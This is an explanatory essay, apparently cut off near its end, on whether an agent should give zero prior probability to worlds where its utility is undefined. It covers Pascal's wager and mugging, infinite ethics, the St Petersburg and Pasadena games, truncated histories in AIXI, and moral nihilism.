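# Should an agent give zero probability to worlds where its own values are undefined?

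## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (anything that makes choices, such as a person or a machine) should choose when it does not know what the world is like. In the standard theory, the agent assigns a number to the value of every possible outcome, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and takes the option with the highest total. Some hypotheses about the world can make the first step impossible. If the universe is infinite and holds infinitely many people, the good and bad in it may not add up to any number, and an agent that gives this possibility even a small probability can lose the ability to rank its options. One proposed remedy, usually called dogmatism, is for the agent to start out nearly or completely certain that no such world is real.

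### Ten lives or one

Suppose an agent can perform act A, which saves ten people, or act B, which saves one, and it counts each life saved as worth 1. It is 0.99 confident that the world is finite. It assigns the remaining 0.01 to an infinite world with infinitely many happy lives and infinitely many miserable ones. The agent values a world by adding up the good and subtracting the bad, which gives no answer in the infinite world.

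| | Finite world (0.99) | Infinite world (0.01) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 10 | undefined | 9.9 + 0.01 × undefined |
| Act B | 1 | undefined | 0.99 + 0.01 × undefined |

The 9.9 and the 0.99 are well defined, but each is added to an undefined term, so both totals are undefined. The theory therefore cannot recommend saving ten people over saving one.

The two undefined terms can't be cancelled against each other. Let u(A) and u(B) be the value of the infinite world after each act. The difference between the totals is 8.91 + 0.01 × (u(A) − u(B)). We would like u(A) − u(B) to equal 9, since A saves nine more people there as well, but the agent's utility function doesn't define either value, so the subtraction is undefined too. Using infinity as the value doesn't help much. Suppose the infinite world held only happy lives and the agent valued it at ∞. Adding a finite number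 to ∞ gives ∞ again, so both acts would have a total of ∞ and the agent couldn't rank one above the other.

An *undefined-value world* is one that the agent's utility function does not assign a value to or cannot compare with other worlds. *Contamination* occurs when one improbable outcome with an undefined value makes the total expected utility undefined.

### Credences and priors

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two core norms for credences. First, they should obey the axioms of probability: no credence is negative, the credence that some possibility is true equals 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Second, they should change only through conditionalization. The agent gives zero credence to every possibility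 that the new evidence rules out, then scales up the remaining credences until they sum to 1 again.

The prior is the credence an agent holds before it takes the evidence under discussion into account. Bayes' theorem connects it to the credence afterwards. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

Cr(H given E) = Cr(E given H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E).

Suppose the agent above, with its prior of 0.01 in the infinite world, learns that astronomers have reported a measurement that had probability 0.8 if the universe is infinite and 0.2 if it is finite. Before the report, the agent's credence that the universe is infinite and the measurement would occur was 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. Its credence that the universe is finite and the measurement would occur was 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198. Dividing 0.008 by the sum of the two, 0.206, gives the agent's new credence in an infinite world, about 0.039. This is nearly four times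 the prior, but still low because the prior was low.

The axioms and the updating rule leave largely open which probabilities an agent should start with. A Bayesian might hold that rationality requires only coherence, meaning that the agent's probabilities obey the probability calculus. On that view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* points out, a strict atheist who gives God's existence probability 0 breaks no rule. Many philosophers think a prior should meet further requirements, and much of the dispute over dogmatism is about what those should be.

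### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns each outcome a real number that represents how much the agent values it. In the case above, the function counts lives.

The expected utility of an option is the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes. A *prospect* is an option described by its outcomes and their probabilities. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, give the example of a coin bet that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails, for someone who values every dollar equally. Taking the bet has expected utility (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5. Declining it has expected utility 0, so someone who maximizes expected utility takes the bet.

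Hájek and Jackson say that rationality requires choosing an option that maximizes expected utility, *if there is one*. That proviso makes no difference in most decisions, but it matters in the choice between A and B. Neither act has an expected utility, so neither has the highest, and strictly speaking the theory gives the agent no advice rather than bad advice.

### The proposal in two strengths

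A *dogmatic prior* gives zero or extremely low probability to hypotheses because of how much value they put at stake, or because they leave value undefined. Suppose the agent's prior gives the infinite world probability zero. As long as worlds with probability zero drop out of the expected utility sum, act A has expected utility 10 and act B has 1, so the agent chooses A and saves the ten.

In the milder version, the agent gives the hypothesis a tiny probability, perhaps one in a trillion. The appeal is easiest to see when the stakes are huge but finite. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Pascal's mugging* describes a prior on which the chance that anyone has the power to affect 10ⁿ people is roughly 1 in 10ⁿ. Each tenfold increase in the number of people then makes the probability ten times smaller, so the expected stakes stay level. This is called a *leverage penalty*. It is much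 less clear whether anything similar helps when a value is undefined, because multiplying an undefined quantity by one trillionth seems to leave it just as undefined as multiplying it by one hundredth.

The proposal raises two questions: whether the prior gives the agent back a ranking of its options, and whether a rational believer may adopt it. These are independent, since a prior could restore the ranking without being reasonable to believe, or the reverse. People ordinarily think that a credence in an infinite universe should depend on cosmology, and perhaps on how simple the rival theories are. An agent who adopts a dogmatic prior seems to base its credence instead on the fact that its own arithmetic would otherwise fail. In the zero version, no later measurement could change the agent's belief, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the evidence by a prior of 0. Cromwell's rule warns against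 this.

### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

The oldest version of the difficulty is Pascal's wager, from Blaise Pascal's *Pensées*. Pascal gave prudential reasons for believing in God, where earlier writers had looked for proofs. In its modern form, the argument assigns infinite utility to wagering for God if God exists, and finite utilities to the other three combinations of act and fact. Let p be the agent's probability that God exists. Wagering for God has expected utility ∞ × p plus a finite term, which is infinite for any positive p, while wagering against God has finite expected utility. The agent should therefore wager for God whenever p is positive. If p = 0, the infinite term vanishes under the usual convention that ∞ × 0 = 0, so the argument fails for a strict atheist, whose zero prior is a defence against infinite value.

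Pascal's wager leads to a worse problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "Pascal's Revenge". Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of ∞ is ∞, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as wagering outright. So does going out for a hamburger, if there is some small chance that you will end up a believer. If Pascal's premises are true, then practically every action ties for the highest expected utility. Someone who rejects those premises without being certain they are false still gives them a tiny positive probability, so the infinite term enters that person's calculations too. If the same person also gives a tiny probability to some source of infinite *negative* utility, every option has an expected utility of ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. This is the same problem that the agent choosing between A and B faces.

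Pascal's mugging raises a related problem without infinities. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers; even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. Yudkowsky was considering Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that gives a hypothesis lower probability the longer the computer program needed to state it. A short program can specify an enormous number, so the number of lives in the threat can grow far faster than the threat's probability shrinks. If an agent reasoned strictly in this way, such threats would govern everything it did. Yudkowsky considered lowering the probability of hypotheses that require enormous computations,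 but wrote, "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" The same doubt applies to dogmatic priors in general.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the case into a dialogue with more manageable numbers. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. He therefore expects to gain about 100 happy days by giving up one, and he hands over the wallet. When Pascal doubts the mathematics of infinity, the mugger assures him that the offer is finite. Unlike the agent with acts A and B, who gets no answer, Pascal has well-defined expected utilities, but they lead to an answer almost nobody can accept.

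The two troubles are more closely related than they look. In the summer of 2006, Yudkowsky discussed a variant of the mugging with several people, including the mathematician Peter de Blanc. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, then considered an agent that gives positive probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with its data, with those probabilities never falling below some positive computable function. For such an agent, a computable utility function yields convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded, meaning that it stays between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that interacts with its environment over many steps and values what it perceives. The proof builds a sequence of possible environments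 whose utilities grow fast enough to offset their shrinking probabilities, so that infinitely many terms in the sum are at least 1. If utility is computable and unbounded in both directions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Each environment in the sequence is like a mugger's offer, with a finite value, and the expected utility is undefined only because the sum over infinitely many of them does not converge.

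The mugging later became a standard test case in work on the ethics of large stakes. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, argued that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless (accepting arbitrarily long odds for enormous gains), be timid (giving up arbitrarily great gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk), or deny that "better than" is transitive. On 11 February 2023, tobycrisford replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, that one could escape this by choosing a prior that makes it very unlikely that one's actions have such large effects and gives zero probability to infinite ones. The post noted that people tend to raise this solution, label it "dogmatic" and move on, and asked what was supposed to be wrong with it.

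### Beliefs, values, and the rule that combines them

An open-minded prior and an unbounded utility function of this sort leave an agent with no way to choose between policies, so De Blanc's 2009 paper ends by asking which of the two to change. De Blanc mentions options including a smaller set of hypotheses, and suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest. Using a smaller set of hypotheses in effect gives zero prior probability to any environment left out of it.

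The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives a utility function and a probability function as the first two components of expected utility theory. The theory also needs a rule for combining them. An agent that has difficulty with acts A and B could therefore change what it believes, what it values, or how it combines the two, and the answers in the literature fall roughly into these three groups.

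Dogmatism changes the beliefs. The agent moves the 0.01 to 0, or to something minute, and leaves everything else alone.

Bounding the utility function changes an agent's values in finite worlds too. An agent that had valued every life equally would have to value the billionth life saved less than the first, and further lives eventually at almost nothing. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, objects to bounded utility because it requires people to change their values "even in finite cases" to get around what Ord regards as a technical problem with infinite ones.

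Changing the rule of combination leaves the probability of the infinite world at 0.01. The agent might leave that world out when it compares the acts, and choose A because 9.9 is more than 0.99. In this choice it behaves exactly like the agent with the zero prior. But the two would bet differently on what a telescope will show, because only the agent with the zero prior has ruled out an infinite universe. Ord's approach also mostly changes the rule of combination, though it affects values too. Ord redefines infinite sums, using a number system with many different infinite sizes, so that adding 7 to one term raises the total by exactly 7 even when the total is infinite. With this arithmetic, saving ten people could again count for more than saving one in the infinite world.

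How far any of these changes would help depends on why the utility function gave no number in the first place.

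## What it means for a utility function to be undefined

A utility function can fail to give the agent a usable number for several reasons. The good and bad in a world may not add up to a total. A gamble may include both a chance of infinite good and a chance of infinite bad. A gamble may also have infinitely many possible payoffs, all finite, but no average. Or the agent may face an outcome that its utility function doesn't cover. An agent certain that the universe is finite would avoid only some of these problems.

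### Infinitely many good and bad lives

A world could contain infinitely many happy lives, each worth +1, and infinitely many miserable lives, each worth −1. To find the total, the agent has to add these values in some order, and the answer depends on the order.

| Order of counting | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One happy life, then one miserable | (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … | 0 |
| Five happy lives first, then one of each | 5 + (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … | 5 |
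| Two happy lives, then one miserable | (1 + 1 − 1) + (1 + 1 − 1) + … | +∞ |
| One happy life, then two miserable | (1 − 1 − 1) + (1 − 1 − 1) + … | −∞ |

Each order counts every life exactly once, even the order that takes two happy lives for each miserable one. The hundredth bracket includes the hundredth miserable life, and the agent never runs out of happy lives. Bostrom (2011) uses regroupings like these in *Infinite Ethics* to explain why the sum is undefined.

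Some infinite collections do have a total. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011), in *Value without Absolute Convergence*, give the example 1, −1/2, 1/4, −1/8 and so on, which adds up to 2/3 in any order. Whether a collection has a total depends on G, the sum of all the good, and L, the sum of all the bad with the minus signs dropped. If G and L are both finite, the total is G − L, which here is 4/3 − 2/3. If only G is infinite, the total is +∞, and if only L is infinite, it is −∞. If both are infinite, no total holds for every order.

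Lauwers and Vallentyne think that one order of addition is sometimes the right one. Suppose a person lives forever and has days worth 1, 1, −1, repeating. Days come in a natural order, and adding their values in that order gives +∞, which Lauwers and Vallentyne accept as the value of the life. But people have no natural order, so we can't use the same reasoning to find the value of a world whose total is a sum over people.

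Bostrom calls a world *canonically infinite* if, for some fixed positive amount ε, it contains infinitely many things (lives, experiences or whole societies, for example) worth at least ε and infinitely many worth −ε or less. G and L are both infinite in any such world. Bostrom thinks we probably live in one. On the standard Big Bang model with the simplest topology, a flat or open universe is infinite, and the data suggest that ours is flat or open. If there are infinitely many planets, each with some chance of producing people, then with probability 1 there are infinitely many people, some happy and some not. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, notes that a flat universe could be finite if its topology is more complicated, but adds that eternal inflation, which implies infinitely many "pocket universes", further supports an infinite one.

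Canonically infinite worlds are a problem for anyone who thinks we should do whatever produces the most total value. A person can do only a finite amount of good, and such a world contains infinite amounts of both good and bad whether or not someone prevents a famine. It seems to follow that what we do never matters ethically, a conclusion Bostrom calls "infinitarian paralysis". Even a small probability of a canonically infinite world is enough to raise this threat. Ranking worlds by average well-being doesn't help either, since changing finitely many lives doesn't change an average over infinitely many.

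As in the choice between A and B, all acts tie if we count only the good, and none has a value if we also subtract the bad. Bostrom treats both cases as paralysis because no act scores higher than another in either.

Bostrom points out that someone can answer Pascal's wager by saying that they don't value heaven infinitely. An agent that values a world by adding up the values of its parts can't give the same answer about a world with infinitely many parts that are each worth at least some ε > 0. The good in that world is infinite, and the agent can deny this only if it stops valuing worlds by addition.

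### A chance of infinite good and a chance of infinite bad

Suppose a ticket gives a 1% chance of endless happiness, which the agent values at +∞, a 1% chance of endless misery, valued at −∞, and a 98% chance of something worth 10. Its expected utility is

0.01 × ∞ + 0.01 × (−∞) + 0.98 × 10 = ∞ − ∞ + 9.8.

We can't cancel the infinities and value the ticket at 9.8, because ∞ − ∞ can't be 0. If it were, subtracting ∞ from both sides of ∞ + 1 = ∞ would give 1 = 0. The probabilities make no difference. A ticket with a 98% chance of endless happiness and a one-in-a-billion chance of endless misery looks far better than one with those chances reversed, but the expected utility of both is ∞ − ∞.

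The agent can rank endless happiness first, the outcome worth 10 second, and endless misery last. It has a problem only when it tries to evaluate a prospect that combines them. Giving an outcome the value ∞ already goes beyond the standard theory, which uses only real numbers, but this extension works well enough until the same sum contains both ∞ and −∞.

Infinite worlds are a natural source of infinite values, but an agent could also assign infinite value to small things. If it put infinite value on keeping a promise and infinite disvalue on telling a lie, the expected utility of a prospect with some chance of each would be undefined, even in a tiny universe.

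### Finite payoffs with no finite average

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If this happens on toss n, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, the player receives 2ⁿ. We can treat the payoffs as units of utility. The expected utility is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

Every payoff is finite, and the player gets 16 or less in fifteen games out of sixteen. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, guess that most people would pay no more than $25 to play. Someone who maximized expected utility would pay any finite price, and would give back any winnings to play again. By the test above, G is infinite and L is zero, so the expected utility is infinite rather than undefined. The agent still cannot prefer a version of the game that always pays 1 more, since ∞ + 1 = ∞.

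In 2004 Harris Nover and Alan Hájek made the case harder by adding losses. In their Pasadena game the coin works as before, but the player wins 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and pays 2ⁿ/n if n is even.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Payoff | +2 | −2 | +8/3 | −4 | +32/5 |
| Probability × payoff | +1 | −1/2 | +1/3 | −1/4 | +1/5 |

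Adding the bottom row from left to right gives the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Adding the same game's terms in a different order, with two gains before each loss, gives (1 + 1/3 − 1/2) + (1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4) + …, which Lauwers and Vallentyne put at 1.5 times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 1.04.

We can rearrange the terms to get any total we like. To get 2, we add gains until the sum passes 2, which takes the eight terms from 1 to 1/15 and gives about 2.02. We then subtract the first loss, 1/2, to get about 1.52, add more gains until the sum passes 2 again, subtract 1/4, and so on. We never run out of gains, because they add up to infinity, and we eventually use every loss. The terms shrink towards zero, so the sum converges to 2. The general result is Riemann's rearrangement theorem, and the same method can also make the sum go to +∞ or −∞.

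Philosophers dispute what this shows about decision theory. Hájek and Nover (2006), in *Perplexing expectations*, hold that the theory leaves the game's value indeterminate, which makes the game more troublesome than the St Petersburg game. Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations in Order*, replies that the theory gives several conflicting answers rather than none, because it rightly makes the value depend on the order of the payoffs. But choosing an order doesn't always produce a value. In Baker's Alternating St Petersburg game, the payoffs alternate between gains and losses (+2, −4, +8, −16 and so on). Weighted by their probabilities, they become 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, so the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. These are the same numbers as in the world of happy and miserable lives, but here each one belongs to a different possible result of a single game.

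The missing number also prevents comparisons that look easy. The Altadena game is the Pasadena game with 1 added to every payoff, so it is better however the coin lands. Yet Sprenger and Heesen cite Fine's 2008 result that an agent can prefer the Pasadena game without violating the standard axioms of expected utility.

Easwaran proposed in 2008 that we value the Pasadena game by its long-run average. If someone plays it many times, the average payoff will very probably be close to 0.69. But with probability 1, a player who keeps going will see the average rise as high as you like at some points and fall as low as you like at others. Sprenger and Heesen object that the proposal requires the agent to neglect some very improbable results, and that nothing determines which ones. The remaining game is infinitely good if the agent neglects the biggest losses, and infinitely bad if it neglects the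 biggest gains.

The Pasadena game requires an unlimited range of *possible* payoffs, but not an infinite world, because each play ends, with probability 1, in a finite win or loss. De Blanc's 2009 proof also relies on an agent with an unlimited range of possible payoffs. An agent could be certain that the universe is finite and still have this problem.

Peterson (2013), in *A Generalization of the Pasadena Puzzle*, shows that the reordering problem arises even when the agent can predict everything that will happen. If an act is certain to affect infinitely many people, by 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, the outcome itself has no fixed value.

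### Outcomes the function does not cover

A utility function assigns values to a set of outcomes, called its domain. If a chess player's utility function covers only wins, losses and draws, it is undefined for a game that both players abandon halfway.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) discusses a gap of this kind in AIXI, a mathematical model of a general learning agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI takes actions and receives percepts, which consist of observations and rewards. It doesn't know its environment, so it applies a form of Solomonoff induction to a vast class of programs that might describe that environment. Some of these programs predict the agent's percepts for a while and then stop. No algorithm can identify all the programs that stop, so the agent can't just leave them out.

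When a program may stop, the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the first bit of a sequence is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, which leaves 1/2 assigned to neither. If the agent's utility function covers only infinite histories, it is undefined for a history that breaks off, so someone has to stipulate a value.

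When an interaction ends, the usual assumption is that the agent has died and gets no more reward. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with a "perilous" environment. At each step the agent can take a safe action with reward 1, or a risky action with reward 2 and a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends. A reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. Always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes the risk has a 1/2ᵗ chance of receiving the reward at step t, so taking the risk is worth only 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, and the agent should play safe.

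This advice depends on counting the missing steps as zero. If each has reward c instead, the risky policy is worth 2/3 + 2c/3. It ties with the safe policy at c = 1/2 and beats it at c = 1, where it is worth 4/3. The agent can't work out c from its predictions, because they don't cover the missing steps. Zero can also be a harmful default. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on agents whose rewards are all negative, which become suicidal because death, counted as zero, is an improvement.

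Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that these gaps usually correspond to death. They think it is just as natural to say the agent doesn't know what comes next, and they use the Choquet integral to calculate expected utility on that basis.

A utility function can also become undefined when an agent changes its mind about what the world is made of. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its new model at all, so its goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

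To repair this, the agent needs a translation. If U gives values to states of the old model, and φ maps each state of the new model to one in the old, the agent can value a new state s at U(φ(s)). De Blanc tries this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers it has five. A computer searches for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor match the ends of the old one, and the new middle cell is split about evenly between the two old middle cells. The right-hand end therefore gets utility 1 and every other cell gets 0, as one would hope.

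If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, this translation would give utility 1 to the new second cell and about 0.5 to the middle one. It is hard to say whether that is what the agent "really" wanted. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and offers it as a starting point for work on the problem.

AIXI avoids this difficulty because its goal concerns only its percepts, which stay the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because we want an agent to care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it. A utility function over percepts can also still be undefined in some cases, because a history of percepts can end early.

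### Undefined, infinite, incomparable and unknown

A world's value can be infinite without being undefined. A world with infinitely many happy lives and no bad ones is worth +∞, which ranks it above every world of finite value. *Utility need not be bounded*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with the area under a curve. The area under eˣ is infinite, but the sine curve has no total area because the running total rises and falls forever.

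An unknown value is also different from an undefined one. If an act will save either ten people or twenty, with equal probability, the agent doesn't know how good the result will be, but it can use the average, 15. It can't do this for the world of happy and miserable lives, which has no total even for an agent that knows everything about every life in it. Truncated histories are harder to classify. If the agent just doesn't know what comes next, the rest of the history may have a defined value, but the agent has no probabilities with which to average over the possibilities.

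Askell calls two worlds incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other. Two worlds can both have undefined totals and still be comparable. Suppose they contain the same people, infinitely many happy and infinitely many miserable, and differ only in that one person is miserable in the first and happy in the second. Neither world has a defined total, but the second is surely better.

The same goes for the choice between act A, which would save ten people, and act B, which would save one. If the one is among the ten, then in the infinite world A leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, so the agent can rank the outcomes without having numbers for them. If B would save somebody else, that person is worse off under A, and this argument no longer applies.

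### Askell's argument that incomparability is everywhere

It would be convenient if an agent could always compare infinite worlds directly in this way. Askell argues that it usually can't, given four axioms:

- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same people, and everyone is at least as well off in the first as in the second, then the first is at least as good. If someone is also better off in the first, it is better.
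- Transitivity: if world 1 is at least as good as world 2, and world 2 is at least as good as world 3, then world 1 is at least as good as world 3.
- Qualitativeness: the ranking of two worlds doesn't depend on which particular individuals they contain. If another pair of worlds matches the first pair in every other respect, it has the same ranking.
- The Permutation Principle: for any pair of worlds, and any way of swapping around the roles that people play in them, there is a pair in which people have swapped roles in that way and everything else is the same.

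Askell's main example has two worlds, Clement and Stormy, each with infinitely many islands and four people to an island. On every island, three people are happy in Clement but only one is in Stormy, and the rest are miserable. Nobody lives in both worlds. Almost anyone would say Clement is better.

We can divide the people in each world into three infinite groups. In Clement, A is everyone happy, and B and C are each half of the miserable. In Stormy, D and E are each half of the happy, and F is everyone miserable. By the Permutation Principle, there is a world just like Clement but with Stormy's people, and a world just like Stormy but with Clement's people, and we can choose who gets which role in each.

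| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clement | happy | miserable | miserable | – | – | – |
| Stormy | – | – | – | happy | happy | miserable |
| Duplicate Clement | – | – | – | happy | miserable | miserable |
| Duplicate Stormy | happy | happy | miserable | – | – | – |

Now suppose that Clement is at least as good as Stormy.

1. Stormy is better than Duplicate Clement, by Pareto. The same people live in both, and group E is happy only in Stormy.
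2. Duplicate Clement is at least as good as Duplicate Stormy, by Qualitativeness, because this pair matches the original pair in everything but who is who.
3. Duplicate Stormy is better than Clement, by Pareto, because group B is happy only in Duplicate Stormy.
4. By transitivity, Clement is better than Clement, which is impossible.

So Clement is not at least as good as Stormy. If we instead split Clement's happy people and Stormy's miserable people into two groups each, the same kind of argument shows that Stormy is not at least as good as Clement, so the two worlds are incomparable.

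The argument works because the groups are infinite. Half of Stormy's happy people can fill every happy role in Clement, even though Clement has three times as many happy people on each island. With only four islands, Clement would have twelve happy roles and Stormy four happy people. Eight of Stormy's miserable people would have to be happy in Duplicate Clement, so the first step would fail.

Askell then generalizes the result. Two worlds with different, countably infinite populations are incomparable whenever they have the same lowest and highest levels of well-being and each world has infinitely many people at each of those levels. Worlds with the same people can be incomparable too. If three infinite groups have well-being 1, 3 and 7 in one world and 7, 4 and 1 in the other, neither world is at least as good as the other.

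Pairs of infinite worlds that Pareto can rank are very rare. Askell compares this to a game in which two players repeatedly flip a coin each, and a player wins a round by getting heads when the other gets tails. One world being better than another by Pareto is like one player never losing a round in an infinite game. Askell concludes that incomparability between infinite worlds is "ubiquitous", and that anyone who denies that comparable pairs are incredibly rare has to reject one of the four axioms.

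None of them is easy to reject. Without Qualitativeness, the ranking of two worlds could depend on whether a certain person in them was Barack Obama or an exact duplicate of him. Some people would reject the Permutation Principle because they think nobody could have had different parents, so the people in Stormy couldn't take on just any role in Clement. Askell replies that the swapped worlds need only be logically possible, and that even a restricted version of the principle leaves many pairs of worlds incomparable.

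Rejecting Pareto would help the most. We could then compare worlds place by place, counting over larger and larger regions, and Clement would rank above Stormy. Derek Parfit's view that experiences matter more than who has them gives this some support. But Askell shows that counting by region can conflict with Pareto, so we might have to deny that a world is better even when it is better for some people and worse for nobody. That seems to me hard to accept, though perhaps no harder than being unable to prefer Clement.

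### Where the gaps are

If an outcome has no defined utility, then any prospect that gives it positive probability has no defined expected utility. A prospect can also lack a defined expected utility even if every outcome has a defined utility, because those utilities can't always be combined into an expectation. A prior that gives zero probability to infinite worlds removes only the cases that require such a world.

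| Case | Where the gap is | Does it need an infinite world? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many lives worth +1 and −1 | Outcome | Yes |
| A chance of +∞ with a chance of −∞ | Prospect | No, if the agent puts infinite value on something finite |
| St Petersburg game (infinite expectation) | Prospect | No, but it needs unlimited possible payoffs |
| Pasadena game (no definite expectation) | Prospect | No, but it needs unlimited possible gains and losses |
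| Peterson's version without probabilities | Outcome | Yes, if the values belong to infinitely many people |
| A history that breaks off | Outcome | No |
| A goal stated in terms of a discarded model | Outcome | No |
| Clement and Stormy | Comparison of two outcomes | Yes |

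## When a low prior is enough and when only zero will do

An agent can sometimes stop troublesome hypotheses from disrupting its calculations by making them very improbable without ruling them out. Whether this works depends on what is wrong with the hypotheses. If an outcome's value is undefined, giving it any positive probability leaves the expected value undefined too, so only zero will do. If every outcome has a finite value but the values have no upper limit, low probabilities can work, as long as they fall fast enough as the values rise.

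### Why any positive probability contaminates

Suppose an agent gives probability p to a world whose value u is undefined, and everything else contributes a real number r to its expected utility. Suppose the total were still some real number t. Then

p × u + r = t, so u = (t − r)/p.

If p is above zero, the right-hand side is a real number, and it would be the value of the world. But the world has no value, so there is no such t.

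This argument works for any p above zero, however small. Suppose act A is worth 10 in the finite world. If p is 0.01, the finite world contributes 9.9 to A's expected value, so anyone who puts that expected value at 12 is in effect valuing A in the infinite world at (12 − 9.9)/0.01 = 210. If p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, an expected value of 12 implies a value of about 2 × 10¹⁰⁰. In both cases, the person has added a number that isn't in the agent's utility function. The argument fails at p = 0 because we can't divide by zero.

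A prior as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰ makes a world's effect on the decision negligible if we know some limit on how large its value could be. Suppose the agent can't say what u is under either act, but knows that it lies between minus one million and one million. If p is one in a billion, the world can change each act's total by at most 0.001, and saving ten people still beats saving one. Some of the histories that break off early probably have such limits too. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and later rewards count for less and less, the missing steps can only add a limited amount. A world with infinitely many happy and miserable lives has no such limits.

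A prospect with an undefined expectation causes the same problem as an outcome with an undefined value. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, considers the chance that somebody, someday, will play the Pasadena game. Any prospect that includes a positive probability of that game has no expected value. Tarsney and Wilkinson similarly conclude in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that, for someone who adds up everyone's welfare impartially, the mere possibility of an infinite future makes the expected total value of every option infinite or undefined.

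### Nihilism has the same effect

Contamination can also come from a moral theory. Some philosophers think that an agent unsure which moral theory is true should judge how good each option is under each theory, then weight the results by its credence in the theories. MacAskill (2013) points out in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* that this method fails badly if the agent has any credence in nihilism.

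An agent could be 99.9% confident in a theory on which all options are equally good and still choose between them using the other 0.1% of its credence, because the theory adds the same amount to every option's expected value. But under nihilism, as MacAskill uses the word, no option is better than, worse than or equal to any other. The agent then has no number to add for nihilism, so even a one-in-a-trillion credence in it leaves every option without an expected value.

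The philosopher Jacob Ross argued that we can assume nihilism is false when we decide what to do, because nihilism never gives us a reason against anything. The principle behind this is roughly that if some theories favour A over B and none favours B over A, we should choose A. MacAskill replies that the principle leads to cycles. Suppose an agent has credence in three theories. One ranks A above B, another B above C, and the third C above A, and each treats all other pairs as incomparable. The principle then recommends A over B, B over C, and C over A.

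Even giving nihilism zero probability wouldn't be enough. Consider a theory that values both human well-being and the natural environment but says they can't be weighed against each other. If there is any chance that an option does better on one and worse on the other, any credence in this theory has the same effect as credence in nihilism.

Dogmatism therefore rules out more than it first appears to. An agent that takes moral uncertainty into account in this way, and wants all its expected utilities to be defined, would have to be certain that the universe is finite, that nihilism is false, and that no important values are incomparable. But serious philosophers defend nihilism and the view that some important values are incomparable, and neither looks like a logical error.

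### Finite payoffs without a limit

Low priors work better against outcomes that are huge but finite. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging*, Pascal expects to gain about 100 happy days by handing over his wallet. If he thought the mugger a thousand times less likely to deliver, he would expect to gain a tenth of a day and would keep the wallet. But the mugger could then offer more. Pascal needs a rule that sets a prior for every possible offer, and the sum of the expected payoffs has to converge.

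In the St Petersburg game, the payoffs are 2ⁿ and the probabilities are 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose we keep the payoffs but change the probabilities to 3 × 4⁻ⁿ.

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Original probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Contribution to expected utility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New probability | 3/4 | 3/16 | 3/64 | 3/256 |
| Contribution to expected utility | 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/16 |

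The new probabilities also add up to 1, and none is zero. The payoffs still have no limit, but each contribution to the expected utility is now half the one before, so the total is 3/2 + 3/4 + 3/8 + … = 3.

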